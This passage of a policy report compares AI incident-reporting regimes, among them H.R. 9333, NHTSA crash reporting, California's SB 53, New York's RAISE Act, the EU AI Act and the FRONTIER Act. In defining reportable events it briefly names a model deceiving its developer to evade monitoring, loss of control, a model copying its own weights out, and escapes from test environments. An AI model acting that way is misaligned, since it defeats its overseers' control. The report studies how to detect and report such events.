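The sponsors introduced the bill mainly as a security measure. The Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross described a programme through which developers could disclose vulnerabilities so that others could fix them before anyone exploited them. Hurd spoke of secure and reliable systems, and only Beyer mentioned "security and safety vulnerabilities". The House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, gives safety and security equal weight. The security framing may have helped the bill, but it did not keep safety out of the first stage.

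### The vote and what happens in January

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 without opposition on 25 June 2026, but sources differ on the tally. The committee's record of the meeting gives the vote as 29 to 0, while Congress.gov, the official legislative website, lists it as 35 to 0. According to the committee, members approved some bills that day by 29 to 0 and others by 35 to 0, so someone may have copied the wrong figure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports dissent on only two of the day's bills, one on AI literacy in schools and one on the energy and water that data centres use. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* gives no tally but confirms that the committee adopted Ross's substitute by voice vote.

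At the same meeting, the committee put off deciding how much funding to authorise for NIST's AI centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Another bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called this insufficient for the centre's many responsibilities and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal so that members could settle the figure later. H.R. 9333 assigns its programme to NIST as a whole, so the centre would not necessarily run it, but the exchange suggests that support for giving NIST new work does not guarantee that it will have the staff to do it.

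H.R. 9333 does not appear to have received a floor vote by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The House then went home early until after the November elections, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026).

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then expires. To survive, H.R. 9333 would have to pass both chambers and get the president's signature within a few weeks, either on its own or as part of a larger bill. Otherwise a member would need to reintroduce it in the new Congress under a new number. The committee's unanimous vote would not carry over, though the next committee might act quickly because of it.

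NIST can do some of the work without a new law. It held a workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026, a month before Ross introduced the bill. McGregor ended his talk there by suggesting topics for NIST to take up, including common data fields, incident management standards, and terminology. These overlap heavily with the study in H.R. 9333. If the bill expires, NIST could continue such discussions, but it would have no duty to build the flaw database and no deadline for reporting its findings to Congress.

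## The case for collecting both kinds from the start

Three American proposals from 2024 would have collected reports of both AI security incidents and AI safety incidents from the start, without the delays in H.R. 9333 or McGregor's plan. The US government has not adopted any of them, but since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving to the road-safety regulator, whether or not there was an attacker.

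### What a security-only system would miss

A reporting system that accepts only security incidents can miss attacks as well as accidents. Suppose a hospital's AI system starts recommending doses that are too high because someone has tampered with its training data. The doctors see only the wrong doses and have no reason to suspect an attack, so they would not think to report the problem to an agency that collects reports of attacks. A general system would take their report, and an analyst who had received similar reports from three other hospitals might work out what had happened.

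Grosse and McGregor's route for moving misclassified cases to the security side works only if there is a safety side where someone can log them first. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, avoid this problem by including a question about the cause in the report. The reporter would say whether the incident "occurred organically" or resulted from intentional misuse, and either answer would be acceptable.

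Starting with attacks would also exclude many harms. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes three of the thirteen incidents that volunteers submitted to the AI Incident Database in May and June 2023. A chatbot for people with eating disorders gave harmful advice, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market, and regulators were investigating crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot. The person behind the fake image may have meant to deceive people, but nobody attacked an AI system in any of the three cases. Because these examples were hand-picked, they don't show what share of all incidents involve an attacker. Even a full count would depend on how the database classified cases like the face-swap fraud in Nanjing, and on which cases reached the press.

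The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, has figures that do not depend on the press. Based on the reports it has already received, it expects companies to report about 9,100 crashes a year (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). That is more than all the reports the AI Incident Database held in May 2026. Automation did not cause all of these crashes, because companies must report crashes in which their system was in use even if it was not at fault. But probably very few of them involved an attacker.

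The third argument is that an agency that designs a system for one kind of incident may have to rebuild it to accept the other. NHTSA had a similar problem. Manufacturers already sent it quarterly reports of deaths and injuries, but only where someone had blamed a defect, and the reports did not identify vehicles with automated driving. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency could not use these reports to find defects in the new technology, so it created a separate system. Early choices about that system have since become hard to change. In 2026 NHTSA rejected several proposed changes because they would require costly overhauls, and it warned that altering one threshold could make new reports hard to compare with old ones.

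This argument is weaker than the other two. NHTSA added a second system when it needed one. And if Bieringer and colleagues are right that general incident forms do not suit attacks on AI, even an agency that collected both kinds from the start might need two forms. It could still use the same intake desk, triage staff and case reference numbers for both forms.

### Three designs from 2024

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced on 1 May 2024, would have covered both AI security and AI safety incidents from the start. Within a year, NIST would have had to work with CISA to set up a voluntary public database of both kinds. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could have reported confirmed or suspected incidents. NIST would have given all reports of the same event one identifier and recorded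 whether it was a security or a safety incident. NIST would also have had 180 days to start adding AI security vulnerabilities to the NVD, and CISA would have had the same deadline for the CVE list.

The bill defined safety and security incidents, while the later House bills left the definitions to a study. A safety incident was an event that increased the risk that an AI system would cause physical or psychological harm, or endanger life, health, property or the environment. A security incident was an event that made it easier for a third party to extract information about an AI system or manipulate it. Neither definition required actual harm, so both could cover near misses. The definitions also overlapped, so the tampering at the hospital would have counted as a security incident, because a third party had manipulated the system, and as a safety incident, because it put patients at risk.

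NIST would have published only some of what it received. It would have decided whether each incident showed a "material" risk, and given priority to incidents involving critical infrastructure, severe consequences or widely used systems. The bill protected the identities of those affected, but its rules for the database did not provide for coordinated disclosure, which a public database that includes attacks would need.

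The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. By then the House Science Committee had approved H.R. 9720, which replaced the incident database with a study and so postponed collecting both security and safety incidents. Nothing in the bill suggests that the sponsors thought reports of attacks would easily win support.

Croxton and colleagues published a broader plan in June 2024 through the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. They wanted Congress to create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST, for failures, accidents, security breaches and dangerous capabilities discovered before they harmed anyone. The hub would start with the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards and develop its own categories from the reports. The form would require very little information but leave room for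 a lot of detail, and people filing reports could choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff. Companies that shared their reports would get earlier or fuller access to reports from others.

The plan would have cost an estimated $10–25 million a year, far more than H.R. 9720, which did not fund staff to handle reports. Croxton and colleagues preferred NIST to CISA because they doubted CISA had the expertise to deal with harms such as algorithmic discrimination. They also proposed protecting employees who report their employers, which matters if companies have legal reasons to keep quiet.

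Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, backed the hub in Robusto's memo *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*. The group also supported the Secure AI Act and H.R. 9720. Congress has not created the hub.

Both of these designs relied on voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in March 2024, thought this would leave too many gaps. They proposed a hybrid system in which organisations would have to report certain incidents and could choose to report others, while journalists and members of the public could report what they had seen. A central authority would set the minimum information required in every report, and individual agencies could require more. An independent board would investigate the most significant cases.

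Dixon and Frase's best evidence comes from hospitals. New York's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme received only 176 reports from the state in a similar period. The voluntary scheme covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, which may explain part of the difference. They also point out that NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, but recorded 522 crashes in less than two years once reporting became compulsory. This comparison is less convincing, because investigating a crash takes far more work than receiving a report.

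These figures support compulsory reporting more than they support a broad remit. A voluntary database open to both kinds of incident could still receive very few reports of either. But Dixon and Frase also found a problem with narrow remits in China, whose AI rules emphasised illegal activity and rule violations. They thought this emphasis could leave out vulnerabilities and attacks, which a security-first system would collect. Their paper left the choice of reportable incidents to later research, and the US has not built the national system they proposed.

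### How crash reporting works

NHTSA has come closest to CSET's hybrid, though only for vehicles. It requires reports from 106 named companies and also takes complaints from the public. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires a report if an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash with certain results. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, while a Level 2 system steers and controls speed but needs a driver to keep watching the road.

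| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the results above | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle crashed alone or hit something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

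The order defines a crash by physical impact, not by cause. Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and a driverless car fails to recognise it and hits a cyclist. The company has to report the crash within five days, whether or not it knows about the stickers, just as it would if the car had missed a clean sign. It cannot wait until it has checked the facts, because the duty begins when it learns of an alleged crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. NHTSA says this broad, objective definition spares companies subjective judgements about what counts.

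A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It estimates that each takes two hours, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time, and that the staff time costs about $2.4 million in total.

The agency uses the reports to decide what to investigate, and says reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, a developer of driverless cars, over 16 crashes in Texas. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because its software could change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. NHTSA also relies on complaints and press reports, so such cases may not be due to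 the order alone.

The data have serious gaps, especially for Level 2 systems. In early 2024, two Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second a month later from federal investigators, according to Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation. The data the cars sent to Ford did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an air bag deploying. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concluded that NHTSA's Level 2 database probably does not show the full extent of such crashes, and recommended that new cars notify their makers automatically.

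This makes it hard to compare companies. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns about more of them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns of this and notes that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Some reports are duplicates, and early ones may be incomplete or wrong.

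The order also doesn't cover harm that occurs without a collision. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers to find ways to stop driverless cars from entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). A patient could die because an ambulance was delayed, and no one would have to file a crash report. NHTSA can still investigate these cases, but it has declined to require reports of near misses because they would create extra work for companies.

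### Definitions and lawsuits

McGregor and others who would start with security expect a wide remit to cause disputes over definitions and liability. Crash reporting shows that a government can collect reports of safety incidents despite such disputes. It is also an exception to McGregor's claim that no regulator has had the job of tracking the harm software causes, because the crash-reporting order explicitly covers driving software.

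When NHTSA sought to renew its approval to collect the reports in 2026, commenters including the car industry's main trade group and Consumer Reports raised concerns about the meaning of "crash" or "notice". NHTSA kept both definitions. Most of the 14 comments supported continuing the programme, and the public seems to favour it too. In a Consumer Reports survey in January 2026, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving vehicles.

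But a crash is unusually easy to define. If a companion chatbot makes a user more depressed over six months, there is no single moment of impact, and doctors may disagree about whether the chatbot was responsible. The Secure AI Act's definition included psychological harm, so NIST would have had to decide such cases. An agency could choose a simpler trigger, such as a death or hospital admission after the use of an AI system, but it would miss other harms, as NHTSA does with blocked ambulances.

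The order only partly addresses liability. Companies report allegations without having to agree with them, so a report is not an admission of fault. NHTSA publishes the data every month, but a company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential, including the written account of what happened. Consumer Reports objects that researchers often need this account to understand a crash. Companies have to justify the request as protecting business information, but confidentiality can also keep a damaging description from people who might sue.

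The programme has also been cut back. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* points out that the 2025 version no longer requires reports of Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing but nothing more serious happened. The order runs for three years, until April 2028, although NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

NHTSA's crash reporting differs from the 2024 proposals most in its legal backing. NHTSA could begin collecting crash reports without a new law because Congress had already authorised it to demand information from manufacturers and order recalls of unsafe vehicles. NIST has no comparable power over AI companies, and neither the Secure AI Act nor the proposed hub would have required them to report anything.

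## The case for staging by severity or by who must report

NHTSA's crash reporting covers crashes whatever their cause, but only from a fixed list of companies, and it excludes many minor crashes. Legislators in three American states and the EU have taken much the same approach to AI. Their laws start with the most serious events or with a small group of developers, and mostly do not depend on whether there was an attacker.

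### Reasons to start with the worst

An agency can often tell how bad an event was long before it knows the cause. At the hospital with the tampered training data, staff might notice deaths from wrong doses within days, while an investigator could need months to discover the tampering. An agency that accepts reports of deaths could take the case immediately.

A high threshold also spares most companies the paperwork. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lawmakers said they wanted to alert policymakers to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Obernolte, who co-sponsored H.R. 9720, made a similar case for a federal bill in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, saying it would concentrate on the largest developers and the most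 advanced models. The largest developers can afford staff to write reports quickly, and there are few enough of them for a small office to follow closely.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, predicted in 2024 that the US, the EU and China would all require reports of "severe" AI incidents within two to three years, meaning those that cause death, injury, large financial losses or the disruption of critical infrastructure. It expected some of these duties to come from general laws. China's draft rules of December 2023 on cybersecurity incidents, for example, sorted events into four grades and required reports of the top three within an hour. They did not mention advanced AI models, but an outage that one caused could still have qualified. The prediction has largely come true in the EU and in three American states, though Congress has not passed a general AI reporting law.

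### What the laws require

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) are similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as systems employers use to choose between job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have a separate duty, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can meet it.

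| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, Article 73 | EU, code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
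| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Set by each member state | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the underlying duty |
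| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 in the act as first adopted | Underlying duty from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

The date for Article 73 is less certain than the others. The article has little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, in some cases until August 2028.

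Under the American laws, who must report depends on whether a developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is simple to state, but a developer that trains its models efficiently could build a very capable one without reaching it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but the law does not require it to review the list of reportable events.

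In all three states, anyone who trains a model above the threshold must report incidents, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still working out what happened may believe it has more time. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If a developer in any of the three states discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

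The state laws offer companies some confidentiality. The public cannot obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests, and the agencies will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. Companies still face the legal risk that McGregor describes, because none of the three laws protects them from lawsuits over the incident itself.

New York and Illinois will charge large developers the cost of running the system. Collecting fees from a few rich companies is much easier than collecting them from every business that uses AI. The fees also give the agencies a source of money that H.R. 9720 lacked, since it depended on Congress for funding.

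Illinois has staged the duties as well. Incident reporting begins in January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and start annual independent audits. The House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

New York, by contrast, scaled back its law before it took effect. The original version covered the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights, critical failures of controls, and unauthorised use of a frontier model, according to the National Law Review. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* says it also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this version brought some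 key definitions into line with California's.

### Which events count

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill Obernolte was promoting, lists similar events but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of the four.

| Event | Security or safety | The three state laws | The FRONTIER Act |
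|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or someone changing or copying them without permission | Security | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | No injury needed |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Either | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Usually safety | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No injury needed |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Usually safety | If it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke it | Same as the state laws |

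The state laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

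These events do not all fit the distinction between security and safety. If a terrorist tricked a commercial model into helping with a weapon, McGregor's rule would make that a security incident, because the model was supposed to refuse. If the terrorist used an unrestricted model, it would not be a security incident, because nobody would have attacked an AI system. If a model began a cyberattack without anyone telling it to, that would be a safety incident. The developer would have to report all three if the harm was great enough, and could classify them later.

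The state laws exclude some of the clearest examples of security and safety incidents. The thief who robbed the trading agent AIXBT did not injure anyone or steal a frontier model's weights, so no developer would have to report the theft. Developers would probably not have to report a teenager's death after months of conversations with a companion chatbot either, unless the chatbot's behaviour amounted to "loss of control", a term that SB 53 does not define.

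Even the theft of an advanced model might go unreported under the state laws. Suppose a criminal gang copies the weights of a company's best model and sells them abroad. The company cannot get every copy back, and the buyers may be able to remove the model's safeguards. The company would not have to report the theft unless it led to a death or injury, which would be too late for a government that wanted early warning of attacks.

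EU law defines a serious incident by its result. In a draft of the AI Act quoted by Convergence Analysis, these results include death and serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious damage to property or the environment. Each can follow from an attack or an accident, and the duty to report is the same either way.

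The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody gets hurt. Most of these are security incidents, but they include a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems, which could happen without an attacker. The code's ten-day deadline for deaths would probably apply to the teenager's case if the chatbot used a signatory's model and the developer learned that the model had contributed. The EU limits who reports but covers a much wider range of harm than the American states do.

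### Two bills in Congress

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, far more than under the state laws. The bill would also replace differing state rules on catastrophic risk with a single national standard.

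Dropping the injury requirement would considerably widen what developers must report. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, interprets "loss of control" as including any model that breaks out of its testing environment. Since no networked environment is completely secure, a developer might have to report harmless escapes that it could fix in an afternoon. The essay's author is not a lawyer, and the Under Secretary might interpret the term more narrowly. But the bill would at least cover the theft of a developer's best model, and could cover events like the 2026 break-ins by AI agents.

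Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, H.R. 9477, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. The bill would give developers seven days to report security breaches, safety incidents and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the department would decide which models to cover and set the thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. It would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents.

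Moran's bill stands out because it covers dangerous capabilities. A developer might discover in testing that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or that it could greatly speed up the development of more advanced AI. Neither discovery is a security or safety incident, since nothing has happened yet. Such discoveries resemble the AI flaws in H.R. 9333, but Moran's bill would require developers to report them.

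LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on Obernolte's bill after its referral to two House committees. H.R. 9333 would require less of companies and has advanced further. Both bills will lapse in January unless they become law first.

### Reporting threats to national security

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes compulsory reporting for only the most extreme threats from frontier AI systems that companies have released to the public. Its three phases are steps in dealing with an incident, not stages in which the government collects more kinds of report.

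In the preparatory phase, before release, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that its system does not pose an unacceptable threat, and supports each claim with evidence. For example, the developer might claim that the system cannot help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity training to attack critical infrastructure. It could support this with a trial in which novices who use the system do no better than those who work alone.

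An incident is then any event that weakens one of these claims. Suppose the developer finds that someone is using its system for guidance while trying to intercept communications at an electricity substation. This is evidence against the claim, so the developer has to report it, even if the power stays on. The event is not strictly an AI security incident, because nobody has attacked the AI system, but "security" in Ortega's title means national security.

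In the rapid response phase, the developer tells a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The developer can call an emergency telephone line or submit a short form describing what led to the incident, the effects so far and what it has done about them. If the danger continues, the agency coordinates the response, for instance by working with electricity companies to restore power.

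The last phase, which Ortega calls "hardening defenses", begins once the immediate danger has passed. The agency can study the developer's documents and the AI system itself to find out what went wrong. It can then require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards, including those not involved in the incident.

The main advantage is that developers do much of the difficult thinking in advance. The OECD defines a serious hazard as an event that could "plausibly" lead to certain harms. Ortega imagines a company discovering that its system will be used to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The employees on duty may know nothing about water infrastructure and be unable to judge whether a disaster is plausible. They could more easily check whether the event contradicts a claim their company has already made.

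As models become more capable, the number of reportable events could also grow without a new law. The case that a weak model is safe might rest on the claim that it cannot help with an attack, which few events would contradict. The case for a more capable model would probably have to rest on its safeguards, so every serious safeguard failure could become an incident.

But the proposal gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would prevent minimal claims, but it would bring back some of the vagueness he criticises in the OECD's definition, because the employees on duty would have to decide what was unacceptable. He also does not specify how strong the evidence must be before it "weakens" a claim.

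### When hardly anything qualifies

A high severity threshold may leave an agency with very little to study. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents did major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, an agency that accepted only reports of major harm would miss more than 99% of them, including many that could have warned of more serious incidents. Convergence Analysis therefore regards mandatory reporting of severe incidents as only a minimum.

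California will provide an early test from 1 January 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services must start producing an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. If the first report lists none, legislators may not be able to tell whether companies had no serious incidents, failed to recognise them or chose not to report them. If it lists two, the office will have to anonymise them, which may mean removing details that would help another developer avoid the same failure.

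Supporters of a high threshold can reply that regulators may learn more from a thorough investigation of one grave event than from thousands of short forms. Nuclear power provides some evidence for this. According to Ortega, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to begin a research programme, which produced new fire safety rules in 1980. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission stationed at least two of its own staff at every nuclear plant.

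This reply works better for Ortega's proposal than for SB 53. The nuclear regulator can investigate an accident and change the rules for the whole industry, and Ortega would give an AI agency similar powers. California's reporting form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The office must review developers' reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect the model or order changes. With so few reports, the office would need much more detail about each one.

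The nuclear regulator also requires reports of failures that occur long before a disaster, even though its reporting focuses on the worst possible outcomes. In 2024 a Connecticut plant had to report that a backup barrier against radiation leaks had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. SB 53 requires similar early reports only when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

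### Starting with fewer reporters

A government can keep a reporting system small by limiting who must report, rather than by accepting only the worst events. The few companies that report to NHTSA file thousands of reports a year, because the agency's rules also cover crashes in which nobody died. This gives its analysts enough cases to look for patterns, even though most businesses never have to file.

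Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, proposed starting with a single reporter, the British government. Writing for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, he recommended three steps to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology:

1. Create a system for the government to report incidents in its own use of AI in public services. It could do this by expanding the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, an existing scheme under which public bodies describe the algorithms they use.
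2. Ask regulators and outside experts where the most worrying gaps in reporting are.
3. Build the department's capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. This would begin with the most urgent gap and could eventually collect reports from all UK regulators.

Shaffer Shane calls the government's own use of AI "low-hanging fruit". Ministers can direct their departments to report failures without first persuading companies to hand over damaging information. His examples of harm include an AI system that wrongly stops someone's benefits, contributes to a miscarriage of justice or gives a student the wrong exam result. These can happen without an attacker, so the British plan would start with many of the ordinary failures that McGregor would leave until later.

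It would also give officials practice with cases that are common enough to compare. If a benefits system made the same mistake in 40 towns, analysts could look for a shared cause, and the department could change the system itself. Officials could learn from these cases without waiting for a disaster at an AI company or guessing what had happened from a short statement.

The government might still be reluctant to record its own mistakes. Someone who lost their benefits can challenge the decision or sue, so departments have some of the same reasons to stay silent as companies. A system that began with public services would also miss many failures elsewhere. One of the cases that led Shaffer Shane to call for incident reporting was the death of a Belgian man in 2023 after an AI system encouraged him to end his life. If the British government had taken only the first step, it would not have received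 a report of a similar death involving a private company's chatbot.

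## Whether security reporting is politically easier

The advice to start with attacks depends on the claim that security reporting is politically easier. McGregor counts security among the "areas of broad consensus" and expects a fight over any government list of AI harms, because such a list could help people sue powerful companies. Congress has already legislated on both kinds of data in other fields, passing laws in 2015 and 2022 to get companies to share information about cyberattacks and a law in 2008 ordering a public database of dangerous consumer products. The later history of these laws gives a rough test of McGregor's claim.

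### The 2015 law on sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the best evidence for McGregor's view. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing a "cyber threat indicator" in line with the act. An indicator is a technical clue to an attack, such as the address of a server that criminals use to control hijacked machines. The act gives companies this protection without requiring them to share anything or act on a warning.

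Hardly anyone opposes this arrangement. In November 2026, 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Business groups wanted a ten-year renewal and hoped to get it through the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal, and in 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to extend the law through 2035.

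Even so, Congress has not passed a long-term renewal. The law expired at the end of September 2025 and has since depended on short extensions in spending bills. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked anything longer. Paul wants to add an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

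A September extension moved the law's expiry date to 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 8 December, House members introduced another spending bill that would briefly extend the law again. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports "a handful" of lapses in two years. The blockade may end in January, when Democrats take over the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is likely to succeed Paul as chair, has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal.

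Paul's objection does not concern whether companies should tell one another about attacks, so it does not contradict McGregor's claim of consensus. But the consensus did not produce a stable law, and a company deciding whether to report attacks on its AI systems would want to know that the protection would still exist next year.

The law also predates most of the attacks McGregor has in mind. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that the law's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add newer techniques such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers.

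### The database of dangerous products

McGregor cites the Consumer Product Safety Commission as an example of the opposite case, calling its power to collect and distribute data on hazardous products "hard-won" and still contested. The Consumer Product Safety Act has long restricted what the Commission may tell the public about a named company's product. Under section 6(b), the Commission must normally send the company the information at least 15 days before publishing it and take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair.

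Congress made an exception in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, passed after a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint. The act required the Commission to build a public database of reports from consumers, doctors, public bodies and others. Manufacturers objected that unverified complaints would hurt their reputations. In February 2011, weeks before the site opened as SaferProducts.gov, the House voted to cut off its funding, but the cut did not become law. Later that year a company sued anonymously to keep a report about its product off the site, and a federal judge in Maryland ruled in its favour in 2012.

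The exception came with limits. The Commission sends each report to the manufacturer, generally within five business days, and publishes it about ten business days after that. The manufacturer can add a comment, ask the Commission to remove confidential information, or argue that the report is materially inaccurate. In August 2011 Congress gave the Commission up to five more business days to consider claims of inaccuracy. The Commission must also tell readers that it does not guarantee that the reports are accurate.

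Companies' own reports stay out of the database. A manufacturer that learns of a possible substantial hazard in its product must tell the Commission, but section 6(b) generally keeps that report confidential unless the Commission takes formal action, the company agrees to publication, or public safety requires it.

This history supports McGregor's prediction of a fight, although the fight was mostly about publication. Companies had been sending the Commission confidential reports about their own products for decades, but they resisted a website where any customer could accuse them by name. The 2008 act, which also set limits on lead in children's products, passed by 424 votes to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate. A government that collected AI safety incident reports confidentially would avoid much of what manufacturers fought over, but the public would learn less.

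### The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks

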